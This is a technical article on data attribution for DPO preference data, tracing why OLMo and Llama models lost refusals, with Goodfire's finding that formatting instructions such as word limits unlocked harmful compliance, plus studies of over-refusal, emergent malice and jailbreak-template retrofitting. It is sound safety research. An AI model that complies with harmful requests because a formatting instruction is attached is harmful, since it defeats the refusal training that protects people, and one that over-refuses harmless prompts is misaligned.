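The formula helps explain the extra refusals. The added term depends on how much each response looks like a refusal, not on whether the prompt warrants one. It therefore weakens the effect of the pairs that correct over-refusal along with those that reward harmful compliance. Filtering has the same flaw. In the invented audit dataset, 300 of the 390 pairs in which a refusal lost have harmless prompts, so most of the deleted pairs could be worth keeping.

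Another experiment in the paper suggests a way to avoid this. Bhalla and colleagues tried to make a model's creative writing more poetic by applying reward shaping only to the roughly 6,400 pairs whose chosen response was creative writing. The style changed on creative prompts, while responses to other prompts stayed nearly the same. Applying the refusal term only to pairs with harmful prompts might protect warranted refusals without adding mistaken ones, but they don't report trying it.

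These trade-offs are easy to miss in Goodfire's own account. The company calls the repaired training a Pareto improvement, meaning a gain on one measure without a loss on another, but it is considering only safety and benchmark performance. Both filtering and reward shaping increased refusals of harmless prompts in all four models compared with plain DPO. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the method, which it is building into Silico, its platform for training and debugging models. Silico costs enterprise customers $1,000 a month per seat, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

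Ai2 (2026), the research institute that makes Dolci and OLMo, describes the safety finding a little more cautiously, saying that Goodfire traced part of the loss to Dolci's pairs. Other researchers can check the finding because Ai2 publishes the data and the intermediate checkpoints.

### The fan fiction that survived filtering

The prompt-based version of the method also found a cluster that people would be unlikely to look for. Its prompts ask for comic stories in which characters from films or television relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The chosen response describes the scene in detail, and the rejected one is a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

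DPO made Llama's stories of this kind more typical of the genre. GPT-5.5 rated the model's responses to 100 similar prompts on seven recurring elements of the genre, and the average rose from 3.26 at the SFT checkpoint to 3.87 after DPO. Bhalla and colleagues then filtered out such pairs in two ways and trained again, but neither filter made a meaningful difference. The score was 3.91 after they deleted the whole cluster (0.3% of the dataset) and 3.83 after they deleted every prompt that contained the relevant words (0.1%).

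So the audit correctly predicted the change, but the pairs it identified were not needed to produce it. Bhalla and colleagues think the habit was already in the model, because Dolci's SFT data contain a much larger cluster of the same stories. Other preference pairs, perhaps ones that reward vivid fiction in general, could then have strengthened it. The researchers didn't test this by filtering the SFT data as well.

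The general loss of refusals is another possible cause. A model that has become more likely to answer any request will also refuse fewer requests for strange fan fiction, even if no pair mentions a pond. Applying the refusal repairs and then rescoring the same 100 prompts would help separate the two explanations.

Other narrow behaviours were also hard to remove. When users asked for resources on sensitive topics, the number of invented web links in the model's answers rose from 37 to 412 after DPO. Filtering out 9,732 pairs with links in the chosen response only reduced the number to 354. Here too, most of the increase must have come from pairs that the filter left in, or from what the model had learned before DPO.

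## Tracing lost refusals to individual training pairs

If a model starts answering requests after DPO that it used to refuse, the developer can use data attribution methods to score each training pair by how much it contributed to this change. The developer can then read the highest-scoring pairs and delete or relabel them.

The score estimates how refusal on a chosen set of prompts would have differed if training had left out a given pair. Measuring this directly would mean retraining the model without that pair. Doing so for each of the 378,000 pairs in the OLMo 2 case below would take 378,000 training runs, and one pair's effect would usually be smaller than the random difference between two runs on the same data. Retraining on subsets of the data takes fewer runs, but still hundreds, as Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods.

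The choice of prompts determines what the scores mean. If the prompts are all harmful, a pair that corrected an over-refusal can score as highly as one that rewarded harmful compliance, since both make the model more likely to answer. A developer who wants the model to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless lookalikes could instead use the log odds of refusing the harmful prompts minus the log odds of refusing the lookalikes.

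### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions estimate how removing a data point or changing its weight would affect a model, without retraining it. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) traces them to robust statistics and describes the estimate as a first-order approximation.

Let φ(θ) be the quantity of interest for a model with weights θ. Here it is the log odds of refusing, averaged over the test prompts:

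φ(θ) = average of [log π_θ(refusal|x) − log π_θ(answer|x)]

The derivation has three steps. First, give pair i a little extra weight ε in the training loss, so that the trained weights θ(ε) minimise

(1/n) Σ ℓⱼ(θ) + ε ℓᵢ(θ)

where n is the number of pairs and ℓⱼ is the loss on pair j. Removing pair i corresponds to ε = −1/n.

Second, use the fact that the gradient is zero at a minimum. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

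H · dθ/dε + ∇ℓᵢ = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how much the loss on the rest of the data rises when the parameters move in each direction.

Third, multiply by −1/n and apply the chain rule:

change in φ when pair i is removed ≈ (1/n) ∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

For DPO, the gradient of a pair's loss is −β σ(−mᵢ) dᵢ, where mᵢ is the pair's reward margin and dᵢ = ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x). The estimate becomes:

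change in φ when pair i is removed ≈ −(β/n) σ(−mᵢ) ∇φᵀ H⁻¹ dᵢ

If the pair's chosen response answers a similar prompt and its rejected response refuses it, dᵢ points away from refusing. The product ∇φᵀ H⁻¹ dᵢ is then negative, so the estimate is positive and removing the pair should make refusals more likely.

We can check the formula on the earlier example, where beta is 0.1 and 40% of labels favour the refusal. Suppose there are 100 labels, all for one prompt, and training can adjust only the log odds of refusing.

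| Change to the 60 labels favouring the answer | Estimated change in log odds | Exact change |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 1 | +0.167 | +0.168 |
| Relabel 1 | +0.417 | +0.415 |
| Remove 30 | +5.0 | +6.9 |

The estimate is almost perfect for one label, but too small for 30, because each removal makes the remaining labels easier to outweigh.

Relabelling a pair generally has a larger effect than removing it, and here the effect is 2.5 times as large. Removing a pair with margin m takes away a pull of β σ(−m). Relabelling takes away the same pull and adds one of β σ(m) in the opposite direction, for a total change of β. Relabelling therefore has 1/σ(−m) times the effect of removal, or about 8 times for a pair with a margin of 2. The estimated effect of removal can be small for a pair the model has already learned, even though reversing the pair could have a large effect.

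### What the cheaper methods drop

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum of a convex loss, but DPO usually stops well short of one. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, justify the approach by saying that the DPO loss is convex. It is convex in the margin but not in the network's weights, because the margin depends on the weights in a complicated way. For a real model, the formula is better understood as a local estimate around the finished checkpoint.

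The Hessian is also far too large to compute, with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion weights. One way to reduce the computation is to take gradients only for a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices that developers train while the original weights stay frozen. Another is DataInf, which replaces the inverse of an average over training examples with an average of inverses, each of which has a simple formula. DataInf's error bound grows with the square of the number of weights in a layer, so the method suits small adapters best.

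TracIn, a method from 2020, leaves out the Hessian. One training step on pair i with learning rate η changes the weights by −η∇ℓᵢ, which changes φ by roughly

η β σ(−mᵢ) ∇φ · dᵢ

*On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution* (2024) calls a one-step score of this kind "local data influence". TracIn adds up such scores over several saved checkpoints. This captures pairs that mattered early but have little weight by the end of training, whose effect an influence function at the final checkpoint would understate. But the sum doesn't reflect whether later training reinforced or undid a step.

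LESS is a more recent gradient method for selecting fine-tuning data. It adjusts the gradients for the Adam optimiser, compresses them with random projections and compares their directions by cosine similarity, again at several checkpoints.

| Method | What it compares | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Gradients, adjusted by the Hessian | Large changes, and training that stops before a minimum |
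| DataInf | The same, with an approximate inverse | Part of the curvature |
| TracIn | Gradients at saved checkpoints | All curvature, and later effects of each step |
| LESS | Directions of compressed gradients | The same, plus the length of each gradient |
| Activation difference | Internal vectors of the responses | Gradients altogether |

It is unclear whether dropping the gradient's length makes tracing less accurate. Jiao and colleagues found that cosine similarity was consistently better than dot products at finding unsafe training data. But in a study of refusals described below, dividing by the gradient's length reversed the order the researchers expected between refusal examples and ordinary ones.

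### Influence scores on preference data

The best evidence that influence scores can find bad preference labels comes from reward models. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) took 15,000 pairs from the helpful part of HH-RLHF and flipped some labels to favour longer responses (6.6% of the pairs) or, in a second experiment, flattering ones (4.2%). They trained Llama-3-8B as a reward model on these pairs, then scored each pair by its estimated effect on a small validation set in which the better response was concise or, in the second experiment, free of flattery.

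The scores separated flipped from unflipped pairs with an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery. Other scoring methods reached about 0.6. At the same false-positive rate as GPT-4o, the method found more of the flipped pairs, by 5 percentage points for length and 15 for flattery.

Min and colleagues also scored the original data, with no artificial flips. Human annotators judged 47 of the 100 highest-scoring pairs to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. But another 38 of the top 100 had correct labels, so relabelling all 100 automatically would have introduced nearly as many errors as it fixed.

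Two practical findings would carry over to refusals. First, a validation set of 50 pairs was enough, but it had to resemble the training data. Using a set from another dataset lowered the AUC for length to 0.62. Second, the slowest step, compressing the gradients, has to be done only once. For 100,000 pairs it took 11 hours, while scoring took about 90 seconds. A developer could therefore score the same pairs separately against harmful and harmless prompts in little more time than a single run takes.

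Finding bad labels doesn't guarantee a better model. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) scored about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, removed the worst 10% and retrained a reward model with 1 billion parameters. Accuracy on 1,000 test pairs rose by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. They had removed the source texts to save computation, so the model rated the summaries without the original texts. This may have limited the gain from better data.

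They also scored pairs by gradient similarity alone, without the Hessian. These scores were no better than random removal at finding the most harmful pairs, but they were better than influence scores at finding the most helpful ones. Removing the top 30% by gradient similarity reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the top 30% by influence left it at 56%. If this holds for refusals, a gradient method that needs little compute might find the pairs that sustain refusing more easily than the pairs that erode it. The evidence comes from one small model and one unusual dataset.

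Li and colleagues applied influence scores to DPO. They trained three Pythia models and Llama-7B with SFT and then either DPO or reinforcement learning, using about 100,000 HH-RLHF examples, and tested the models after each stage for toxicity, stereotyping, ethics, truthfulness and privacy. The privacy test is the closest to a test of refusal. In it, a user gives the model personal information, stresses that it is private, and then asks for it. The models leaked more of this information after training, mostly because of the preference stage. Li and colleagues suggest that training on comparisons of helpfulness had made the models more likely to comply.

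To attribute the change they had observed, Li and colleagues paired each model's response before a training stage with its response after that stage. They divided the scores by the largest one and averaged them over the whole dataset. For DPO in the two larger models, the averages ranged from −0.02 to 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1. These averages are hard to interpret because one extreme pair can shrink the average for the whole dataset. Li and colleagues show that some pairs with high scores look harmful to a human reader, but they didn't retrain with any pairs removed, so nobody knows whether the high-scoring pairs were responsible for the change.

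### Attributing refusal to supervised examples

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied refusal directly, but with supervised examples rather than preference pairs. They fitted a linear formula that predicts Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's log probability of the phrase "I can't" from 75 sparse autoencoder features. Then they took one gradient step on each of 200 examples, half refusals of harmful requests and half answers to harmless ones, and measured how the formula's coefficients changed.

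The method can show that an example has effects its author didn't intend. One refusal of a violent request also changed the coefficients for demeaning requests about protected groups and for questions about copyright. Another refusal, on a sexual topic, mostly made the model associate general requests for information with refusing, which could plausibly lead to over-refusal.

But the formula itself describes the model poorly. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it correctly predicted whether the model would refuse for 69.6% of prompts, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right for 68.0%.

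Habibi and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the 200 examples, with and without the ones their method flagged. The accuracy and recall they report imply these counts, out of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 74 | 4 |
| All 200 examples | 97 | 38 |
| Automatic removal | 96 | 36 |
| Removal after human review | 96 | 28 |

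Automatically removing the flagged examples made almost no difference. When a person reviewed them before removal, the model made ten fewer over-refusals but also lost one warranted refusal. It still refused seven times as many harmless prompts as before fine-tuning. The experiment used one random seed and did not compare this with removing random examples, so the improvement of ten is uncertain.

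### When a refusal looks like the harm it refuses

Attribution methods can fail to distinguish a refusal from the content the model refused to produce. Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations, fine-tuned models on the mixture, and used each method to rank the examples by how much they contributed to unsafe behaviour. In a harder version, the ordinary data also included safe responses to toxic prompts, such as refusals. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The first three methods used Llama-3.1-8B.

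| Method | Without refusals in the data | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of internal vectors | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| LESS | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| WildGuard (safety classifier) | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3 (safety classifier) | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Adding refusals barely affected the classifiers, but the attribution methods ranked many of the refusals as unsafe. Deleting the top-ranked examples would therefore have removed some of the data that trained the model to refuse.

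This task somewhat favours the classifiers over attribution, because it rewards recognising unsafe text, which they were built to do. Gradient methods did better than text search on another task in the benchmark, which involved tracing a fact in the model's output to the training examples that supplied it. Preference pairs may also cause less confusion than single examples. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so subtracting one from the other should remove much of what a refusal and a harmful answer have in common. The benchmark doesn't test preference pairs, so it can't confirm this.

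### From gradients to activations

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, show how gradient methods connect to much cheaper ones that only read a model's internal vectors. They start by replacing the target. Instead of the probability of particular responses, φ becomes v · a(x), where a(x) is the model's internal vector for a test input and v is a direction that represents a trait. Four simplifications follow:

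1. Set the Hessian to the identity, as TracIn does. The score becomes v · M g, where g is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the internal vector, and M describes how an update from the training text carries over to the test text.
2. Set M to the identity too, which leaves v · g.
3. Replace g with the internal vector of the training response minus that of the response the model would have written itself.
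4. To save still more time, leave out the model's own response.

After the second step, the result no longer depends on which test prompt the developer cares about. The third step is more a rule of thumb than a derivation, because the difference between two internal vectors need not point in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For a preference pair, the rejected response can be used in place of the model's own response.

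To test the approximations, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models on datasets in which half the examples were subtly bad, such as unsafe medical advice or faulty maths. This kind of training can make a model malicious on unrelated questions. They ranked the examples with each method, removed the highest-ranked ones, retrained and measured how malicious the model still was. The full concept-based influence function did best throughout. The methods without gradients were competitive when the training examples resembled the test questions, but the simplest one sometimes failed completely on the maths data, where the connection to malice is remote.

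The full method took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, not counting the time to compute the inverse Hessian. The third simplification took 142 seconds and the fourth took 57. The fourth did best on real conversations from OpenAssistant, a public dataset. Fine-tuning on the 5% of the data it ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score as fine-tuning on all the data (67) and a lower malice score (0.8 instead of 2.3, out of 100).

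*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, by Sun, Conmy and Engels, provides separate evidence that activation differences contain useful information about DPO. They found that the safety-related values of OLMo 3 7B Instruct strengthened during SFT and weakened during DPO. By comparing activation differences on the preference pairs with a direction for each value, they could predict the changes during DPO from the dataset alone, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

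### How formatting instructions unlocked compliance in OLMo 2

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) used activation differences to trace a real loss of refusals, then tested the result by retraining. The SFT checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests with or without a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The DPO checkpoint still refused the plain requests but often complied when the instruction was attached. On one prompt, adding a word limit raised its compliance rate from 0% to 95%. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version.

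Nobody had planted this behaviour in the data, so this is a more realistic test of attribution than most, which start from a dataset that researchers have deliberately contaminated.

The method represents the change in behaviour and each training pair as vectors of the same kind:

- For a prompt that the two checkpoints treat differently, run both responses through the SFT checkpoint and average its internal vectors over each response. The DPO checkpoint's response minus the SFT checkpoint's response gives the behaviour vector.
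- For a training pair, do the same with the chosen and rejected responses. Chosen minus rejected gives the pair's vector.

The score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors. A high score means that the change from the rejected response to the chosen one resembles the change that DPO produced.

A single prompt would give a noisy vector, so Xiao and Aranguri had Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests and tested each with and without formatting instructions. They kept 150 for which only the DPO checkpoint complied, and only when the instructions were present. They averaged the 150 behaviour vectors to make their probe. The probe captures something that can cause the behaviour, because adding it to the SFT checkpoint's internal vectors made that model start complying with harmful requests that had formatting instructions. Its responses to plain requests barely changed.

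The formatting instruction's role has at least two possible explanations. DPO may have taught the model that detailed instructions call for an answer. Or it may have lowered the odds of refusing all such requests equally, in which case the formatting instruction mattered only because requests that included it were already closer to the threshold for refusal.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the log odds of refusing start at 12 for a plain request and 5 for one with a word limit, and DPO lowers both by 7. The refusal rate stays above 99% for the plain request but falls from 99% to 12% for the one with a word limit. The steering result fits this second explanation as well as the first. Measuring the log odds of refusing plain requests before and after DPO would help distinguish the two explanations.

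### Removing, relabelling and dropping whole models

Xiao and Aranguri ranked all 378,000 preference pairs, edited the data and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. They then measured harmful responses on 120 real LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts with formatting instructions, using GPT-5-mini as the judge. The reductions are relative to a model trained on the unedited data.

| Edit | Fall in harmful responses | Effect on maths (GSM8K) |
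|---|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% | No noticeable change |
| Relabel the top 30,000 pairs | 78% | Small drop |
| Drop data from four of the 20 generating models | 84% | No significant change |

This is causal evidence that the top 8% of the ranking contributed much of the harm, but because the pairs were removed as a group, we can't tell which of the 30,000 mattered. The remaining 37% of the behaviour must come from other pairs, or from a general effect of DPO that persists after the removal. The effect is also unusually large, since Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found that filtering often did little to change behaviours that OLMo models had learned in SFT.

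Relabelling worked better than removal, as the influence formula predicts, even though many of the 30,000 original labels may have been reasonable. That could be why relabelling also slightly hurt maths performance.

The largest reduction, 84%, came from the least precise edit. A pool of 20 language models had written the responses, and GPT-4o had graded them. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and the rejected one was picked at random from the rest. Xiao and Aranguri calculated what share of each model's chosen responses fell in the top 3,000 pairs, then deleted every pair with a response from any of the four models with the highest shares. If all 20 models contributed equally, that would be about 37% of the dataset, or nearly 140,000 pairs, so the 84% isn't directly comparable with the other two results.

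Each ranking method tested also produced a different set of four models. The most effective set came from a variant of the probe that compares each pair with all 150 behaviour vectors separately and keeps the highest similarity, so it can find a pair that closely matches one form of the behaviour but not the average.

In the main text, Xiao and Aranguri write that removal did not worsen over-refusal on XSTest, but in the appendix they report that both removal and relabelling slightly increased it. The appendix result is more plausible, because both edits leave the data more favourable to refusing.

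### The probe against gradients and a judge

Xiao and Aranguri compared the probe with two other rankings. The first used LESS, adapted to DPO. They trained a LoRA adapter on a random 5% of the pairs, took gradients of the DPO loss at several checkpoints and compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers. The target was the same 150 prompts, with the harmful response labelled as chosen and the harmless one as rejected. The second used GPT-5-mini to rate the toxicity of both responses in every pair. Pairs ranked highest when the chosen response was much more toxic than the rejected one.

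The probe reduced harmful responses the most when 30,000 pairs were removed or relabelled, but LESS and the judge both did better than the probe with the smallest removals, of 3,000 pairs. A developer who wants to delete as little data as possible so has reason to use LESS or the judge. Perhaps the judge easily finds the few thousand most blatant pairs but has little basis for ranking the rest once toxic responses become rare, while the probe can still rank pairs in which the difference is mild. Asking the judge to consider instruction-following as well as toxicity didn't improve its ranking.

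The LESS result is weak evidence about influence functions in general. The adapter was trained on a twentieth of the data and was not the model whose behaviour needed explaining. LESS also omits the curvature term, which Fein and Aranguiz-Dias found useful for identifying harmful pairs.

Scoring the full dataset with the probe took about 12 hours on one H100, or $30. LESS took 128 hours ($320), and the judge cost $500. Xiao and Aranguri describe this as a tenth of the cost "once the probe is trained", which excludes the cost of building it. To find their 150 prompts, they generated 100 responses to each of 8,000 requests, with and without formatting instructions, from two checkpoints. GPT-5-mini scored all 3.2 million responses, while the judge ranking needed scores for only about 756,000. At the same price per response, building the probe would have cost around $2,100 in scoring alone.

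LESS shares that cost because it used the same 150 prompts, but the judge needs no examples of the behaviour. For a single investigation, the judge may well have been the cheapest of the three. The probe becomes cheaper when a developer already has examples of the behaviour or wants to rank many datasets with the same vector.

### What the highest- and lowest-ranked pairs contain

In each of the five highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response complies and the rejected one refuses. Most of the prompts ask for crude or sexual comic fiction about real people or well-known characters, and one asks for a poem that mocks a public figure's looks. High-ranked prompts also often give detailed instructions about tone and format, which fits the idea that the model learned to associate such instructions with answering.

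None of the five pairs concerns fraud, disinformation or another practical harm, yet editing pairs like these reduced compliance with harmful requests in general. The spillover between similarly worded refusals, described earlier, could explain this. But five pairs are a tiny sample of the 30,000. Counting how many of the 30,000 contain a refusal, and on what kinds of prompt, would show whether the ranking mainly selects refusal-compliance pairs or also selects pairs that differ in style.

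Xiao and Aranguri call many of the top pairs mislabelled. Most developers would agree about some of them, such as sexual stories about real people. Satire of a public figure is more debatable, and relabelling that pair would teach the model to refuse something many people consider legitimate.

In the five lowest-ranked pairs, by contrast, a refusal was chosen over a compliant answer. The prompts are similar requests for explicit fiction, roleplay and exaggerated insults. Two of the refusals look like clear mistakes, one to a request for a sarcastic review of a children's programme and the other given because a character in the requested scene cross-dresses. The dataset therefore contained contradictory labels for similar requests, probably because a grader scored each set of responses separately with no fixed policy on such fiction.

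Xiao and Aranguri found the same split when they clustered random training pairs by their similarity to changes on random test prompts. One cluster rewarded compliance with harmful requests and another rewarded refusing them, but the model still moved towards compliance. Editing only the highest-ranked pairs leaves the second group in place, including its mistaken refusals. This would explain the slight rise in over-refusal and is a reason to review both ends of the ranking before retraining.

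## Testing an explanation by changing the data and retraining

A high attribution score only suggests which preference pairs made the model refuse less. To test this, a developer has to change the data and retrain the model.

The score can mislead for several reasons. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) explains that an influence estimate for a group of examples is the sum of their separate scores. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) reviews evidence that in neural networks these calculations can measure something other than the result of retraining without an example. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence scores are inconsistent across random seeds, the numbers that fix the order of the data and other random choices in training. According to *MAGIC* (2025), attribution methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, so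 no method can trace the remaining differences between individual models to the data.

Retraining sometimes confirms the scores. Jiao and colleagues planted false facts in training data, removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each fact, and retrained the model. It repeated fewer of the false facts than it did after removals based on simpler rankings.

### Designing the comparison

A sound test starts every run from the same SFT checkpoint, with the same settings, and changes only the pairs. It needs at least three versions of the data:

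- the original pairs;
- the original pairs without the suspects;
- the original pairs without an equal number chosen at random.

The random removal shows how much of the effect comes from having less data. But few random pairs contain a refusal, so this control is easy to beat. A stricter control removes random pairs that contrast a refusal with a compliant response, to test whether the ranking adds anything to a simple search for refusals.

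Each version also needs to be trained with several seeds. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes five copies of each model that differed only in the fine-tuning seed. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports gaps between two refusal-training seeds of up to 2.3 percentage points in unsafe answers and 8 points in over-refusal on XSTest. A developer who trains each version only once could easily mistake differences like these for an effect of the edit.

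Adding more test prompts measures the same trained model more precisely but doesn't show how another run would turn out. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) therefore treats the retraining run as the unit of analysis. In their work on over-refusal, Chen and colleagues trained each method with the same five seeds and data order, and tested it on the same prompts. They then resampled the seeds and the prompts within each seed 10,000 times, recalculating the difference between methods each time. The resulting interval reflects uncertainty from both the seeds and the prompts.

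The model's sampling adds a third source of noise. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that decisions to refuse or comply flipped on repeated sampling at an average rate of 19.4% at a temperature of 1, a common setting for random sampling, and still 7.8% at a temperature of 0. Sampling several responses per prompt reduces this noise.

Finally, every run needs the same measurements of harmful compliance, over-refusal and general ability, because a model that has learned too little to answer anything usefully could show no harmful compliance.

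### What removing, relabelling and adding show

Removing pairs tests whether the loss of refusals depends on them, given the rest of the data. Adding pairs tests whether they can cause that loss. Relabelling pairs is harder to interpret because it introduces training signal that the original data never contained.

It can also overshoot. Suppose 1,000 refusal-compliance pairs concern prompts that the model treats alike, and the answer won in 550 of them. The SFT checkpoint refuses these prompts half the time, and beta is 0.1. The odds formula then gives these refusal rates at the optimum:

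| Edit | Labels favouring the refusal | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 450 of 1,000 | 12% |
| Remove 100 pairs where the answer won | 450 of 900 | 50% |
| Relabel the same 100 | 550 of 1,000 | 88% |

Retraining without the examples that favour compliance returns the model to its original tendency to refuse. Relabelling those examples to favour refusal moves the model equally far from that starting point, towards refusing more. If some of the prompts are harmless, many of the extra refusals will be mistakes.

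Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared such edits on supervised data. They ranked OLMo 2 7B's SFT examples using influence functions, picked 2.5% of them from either end of the ranking, and then deleted those examples or rewrote their responses. They made the same edits to random examples and kept the training order fixed. The table gives safety scores, where higher is safer. Without edits, the model scored 0.79 on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts and 0.84 on HarmBench.

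| Edit | WildJailbreak: selected | WildJailbreak: random | HarmBench: selected | HarmBench: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Rewrite as refusals | 0.83–0.88 | 0.80 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.84 |
| Rewrite as compliant answers | 0.33–0.47 | 0.35 | 0.42–0.58 | 0.63 |

Deleting examples had almost no effect, regardless of which ones were removed. Rewriting the selected examples had large effects, but so did rewriting random ones as compliant answers, which was about as damaging on WildJailbreak. A large effect from relabelling therefore shows that the new labels have a strong influence, but it is weak evidence that the old ones caused the problem. The comparison needs a control that relabels random refusal-compliance pairs. The same caution applies to the OLMo 2 experiment, where relabelling reduced harmful responses more than removal did.

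When Luo and colleagues rewrote examples as refusals, the XSTest score fell from 0.52 to as low as 0.25, which they attribute to over-refusal. Over-refusal probably explains part of the fall, but the score fell just as far in one of the runs that trained the model to comply, so it doesn't seem to measure over-refusal alone.

### When filtering does no better than chance

Rosser and Lee's data-filtering study, published in July 2026, is the broadest test of removal so far. For six of the seven behaviours they chose, deleting the examples most responsible for the behaviour mostly did not weaken it, though they had expected it to.

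To make repeated training practical, the researchers built a small version of OLMo 3's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage. They took the 7-billion-parameter model after midtraining, a stage between pretraining and SFT, and trained a LoRA adapter on about 25,000 examples, 1% of the SFT data for the reasoning model. The behaviours they tested were bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, siding with China's government, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests while redirecting the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers to 100 questions about each behaviour.

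They ranked the examples in four ways:

- EK-FAC, an influence function with an approximate Hessian;
- activation differences, adapted from the OLMo 2 work;
- a probe, trained to recognise internal activity typical of the behaviour;
- a judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which read every example.

For each ranking, the researchers removed the top 10% or 25% of examples, retrained the model, and compared it with one retrained after removing the same number of examples at random. About 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" near words such as "feelings", yet removing 10% of the data did not stop the model from telling users that their feelings were valid. The probe seemed to work for ethical frameworks, but that model had barely learned to act as an assistant and scored like the midtrained model on the other behaviours.

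The ranking methods weren't simply broken. Rosser and Lee also mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model malicious on unrelated questions, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They then removed the 6,000 examples that each method ranked highest:

| Ranking | Removed examples that were risky advice | Malicious answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
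| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Judge | 97% | 0% |
| Known source | 100% | 0% |

EK-FAC found slightly more of the bad examples than activation differences did, but removing the ones it found helped much less. A method's accuracy at finding bad examples therefore only imperfectly predicts the effect of removing them and retraining.

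Refusal was the exception on the real data, where filtering reduced it more than random removal did. Filtering with the probe or the judge reduced it the most. Rosser and Lee then ran the reverse test, adding examples instead of removing them. A model trained only on coding problems developed most of the other behaviours but no extra refusal. Refusal appeared when they added the top 25% of examples from the judge's or the probe's refusal ranking.

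They suspect that midtraining had already taught the model most of the behaviours as parts of an assistant persona, and that any SFT data would bring them out. OLMo 3's midtraining data include the Tulu 3 instruction data, from which its SFT data partly derive. The model would then have learned refusal during SFT, which would explain why specific examples mattered for it. In support of this, prompting the midtrained model to start its reasoning with "Okay" moved it towards most of the behaviours but not towards refusal. The explanation is incomplete, though, because SFT also appeared to teach the model to validate feelings, yet filtering failed for that behaviour.

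One commenter welcomed the experiments as confirmation of what practitioners already suspected, but found the title, which claims that data filtering works much worse than expected, mildly misleading. One of the researchers agreed that the work isn't relevant to pretraining, where developers also filter data. Another commenter challenged the finding that removing bold text from the training data left the model's use of bold unchanged. In this commenter's quick replication, the model used less bold when it was removed from the right examples, and not only from coding data. The starting model also used bold in 69% of answers, not 29%, though the commenter warned that the two set-ups might differ.

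These results apply only partly to preference data. They suggest that refusal depends on identifiable examples more than most behaviours do. But Rosser and Lee removed examples that taught refusal, whereas a developer repairing a DPO model wants to remove pairs that taught compliance. A model can also start refusing less often with no relevant pairs in its data, as Lu and colleagues showed by training one to find greatest common divisors. Goodfire's OLMo 2 experiment gives more direct evidence because it used full DPO runs and a random-removal control.

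### Adding refusals: the Egida study

In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) tested how many safety pairs it takes to make a released model refuse more. Their dataset, Egida, has 2,949 dangerous requests on 27 topics. Adding versions rewritten with 20 jailbreak templates brings the total to 61,830 prompts.

They ran the training prompts through four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, all already trained with DPO. When a model gave an unsafe answer, they used it as the rejected response and a safe answer from Mistral 7B or Phi 3 Small as the chosen one. This gave each model its own set of 2,153 to 6,410 pairs. The topics and jailbreak styles in the test set did not appear in training.

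Training on the full sets lowered the share of successful attacks by 10 to 30 percentage points. Most of the gain came from the first 2,000 pairs, except in Qwen 7B, which kept improving roughly in proportion to the amount of data. The largest of these runs would cost about $3 for the small models and $20 for the large ones. Llama 8B became safer than Qwen 72B after 1,000 pairs, so the amount of data needed depends heavily on the model.

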